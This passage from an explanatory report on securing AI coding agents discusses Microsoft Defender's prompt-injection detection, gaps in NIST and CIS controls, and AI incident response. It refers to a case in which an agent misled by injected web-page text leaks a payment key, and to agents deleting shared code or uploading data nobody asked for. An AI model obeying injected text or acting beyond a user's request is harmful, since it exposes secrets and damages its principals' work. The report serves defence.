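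Companies can run Defender in block mode or in audit mode, which records a detection but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks and then expanding. This is sensible, since a false alarm in block mode would interrupt a developer's work, but Defender won't stop leaks until the company switches to block mode.

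Microsoft's guides to the feature don't give a detection rate, and there is no well-known independent test. Defender checks for prompt injection at specific points, not continuously. It may not detect an agent that leaks a report by mistake, without any injected text.

### Least privilege, audit and monitoring in the catalogues

AC-6, NIST's least privilege control, already covers agents because it applies to processes acting on behalf of users. However, most of its enhancements in the moderate baseline concern administrator rights. The agent in the example doesn't need those rights, and neither did the Nx Console malware, so a company could satisfy an assessor and still let the agent read every key on the laptop. NIST's draft advice to give agents their own identities would make the control more useful here.

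The audit controls have a similar gap. AU-3 requires a record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identities involved. An EDR record that names the developer can satisfy this without showing that she never asked for the upload. The enhancement AU-3(1), also in the moderate baseline, lets a company require additional information, such as the agent's name, the user's request and the approval decision.

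SI-4, on monitoring, requires a company to detect attacks and unauthorised connections but leaves much of the method to the company. SC-7(5) is more specific about outbound traffic, which it requires the company to block by default and allow only by exception. Companies usually apply this rule at the edge of a network. Applying it to the agent's commands on the laptop would stop more leaks, and tools now exist to do this.

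The Center for Internet Security's guide to agents requires human approval for high-impact actions and encourages fixed checks on every proposed action before it runs. The evidence on approvals supports limiting them to high-impact actions, because people will then see fewer prompts. Automatic reviewers aren't fixed checks, because a model may judge the same action differently another time. Sandbox rules and domain lists fit that recommendation better.

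### What NIST found missing from incident guidance

On 2 November 2026, NIST published IR 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, about a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST identifies several areas that need more work:

- Updates to its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61
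- Resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- Monitoring and collecting evidence
- Sharing information about incidents
- Clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users

SP 800-61 is NIST's main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, says the guide is for every organisation's incident response teams. It works reasonably well when an attacker steals a payment key. It works less well when an agent deletes shared code after misunderstanding a request, because there is no attacker to remove or malware to find, even though the damage may be just as serious.

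Gathering evidence and assigning responsibility are difficult even in the simpler case. The employer has the EDR records, the vendor may have the model's side of the conversation, and a third party controls the web page and may have changed it before anyone looks at it. An employer should find out before an incident what records the vendor keeps and how quickly it will provide them. CoSAI recommends setting up recording of prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to the agent's memory in advance.

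Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) argues that the detection controls in frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately handle AI whose reasons nobody can observe or whose behaviour nobody can control. It warns that an organisation may then shut down far more than it needs to. For example, a company that can't tell which agents read a malicious page might have to turn off every coding agent.

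In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, told the workshop that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. For the leaked payment key, the plan could be to cancel the key, isolate the laptop from the network and stop the agent. The team should also copy the agent's logs, settings and instruction files before anyone wipes the laptop, because they may contain the only record of the text that misled the agent.
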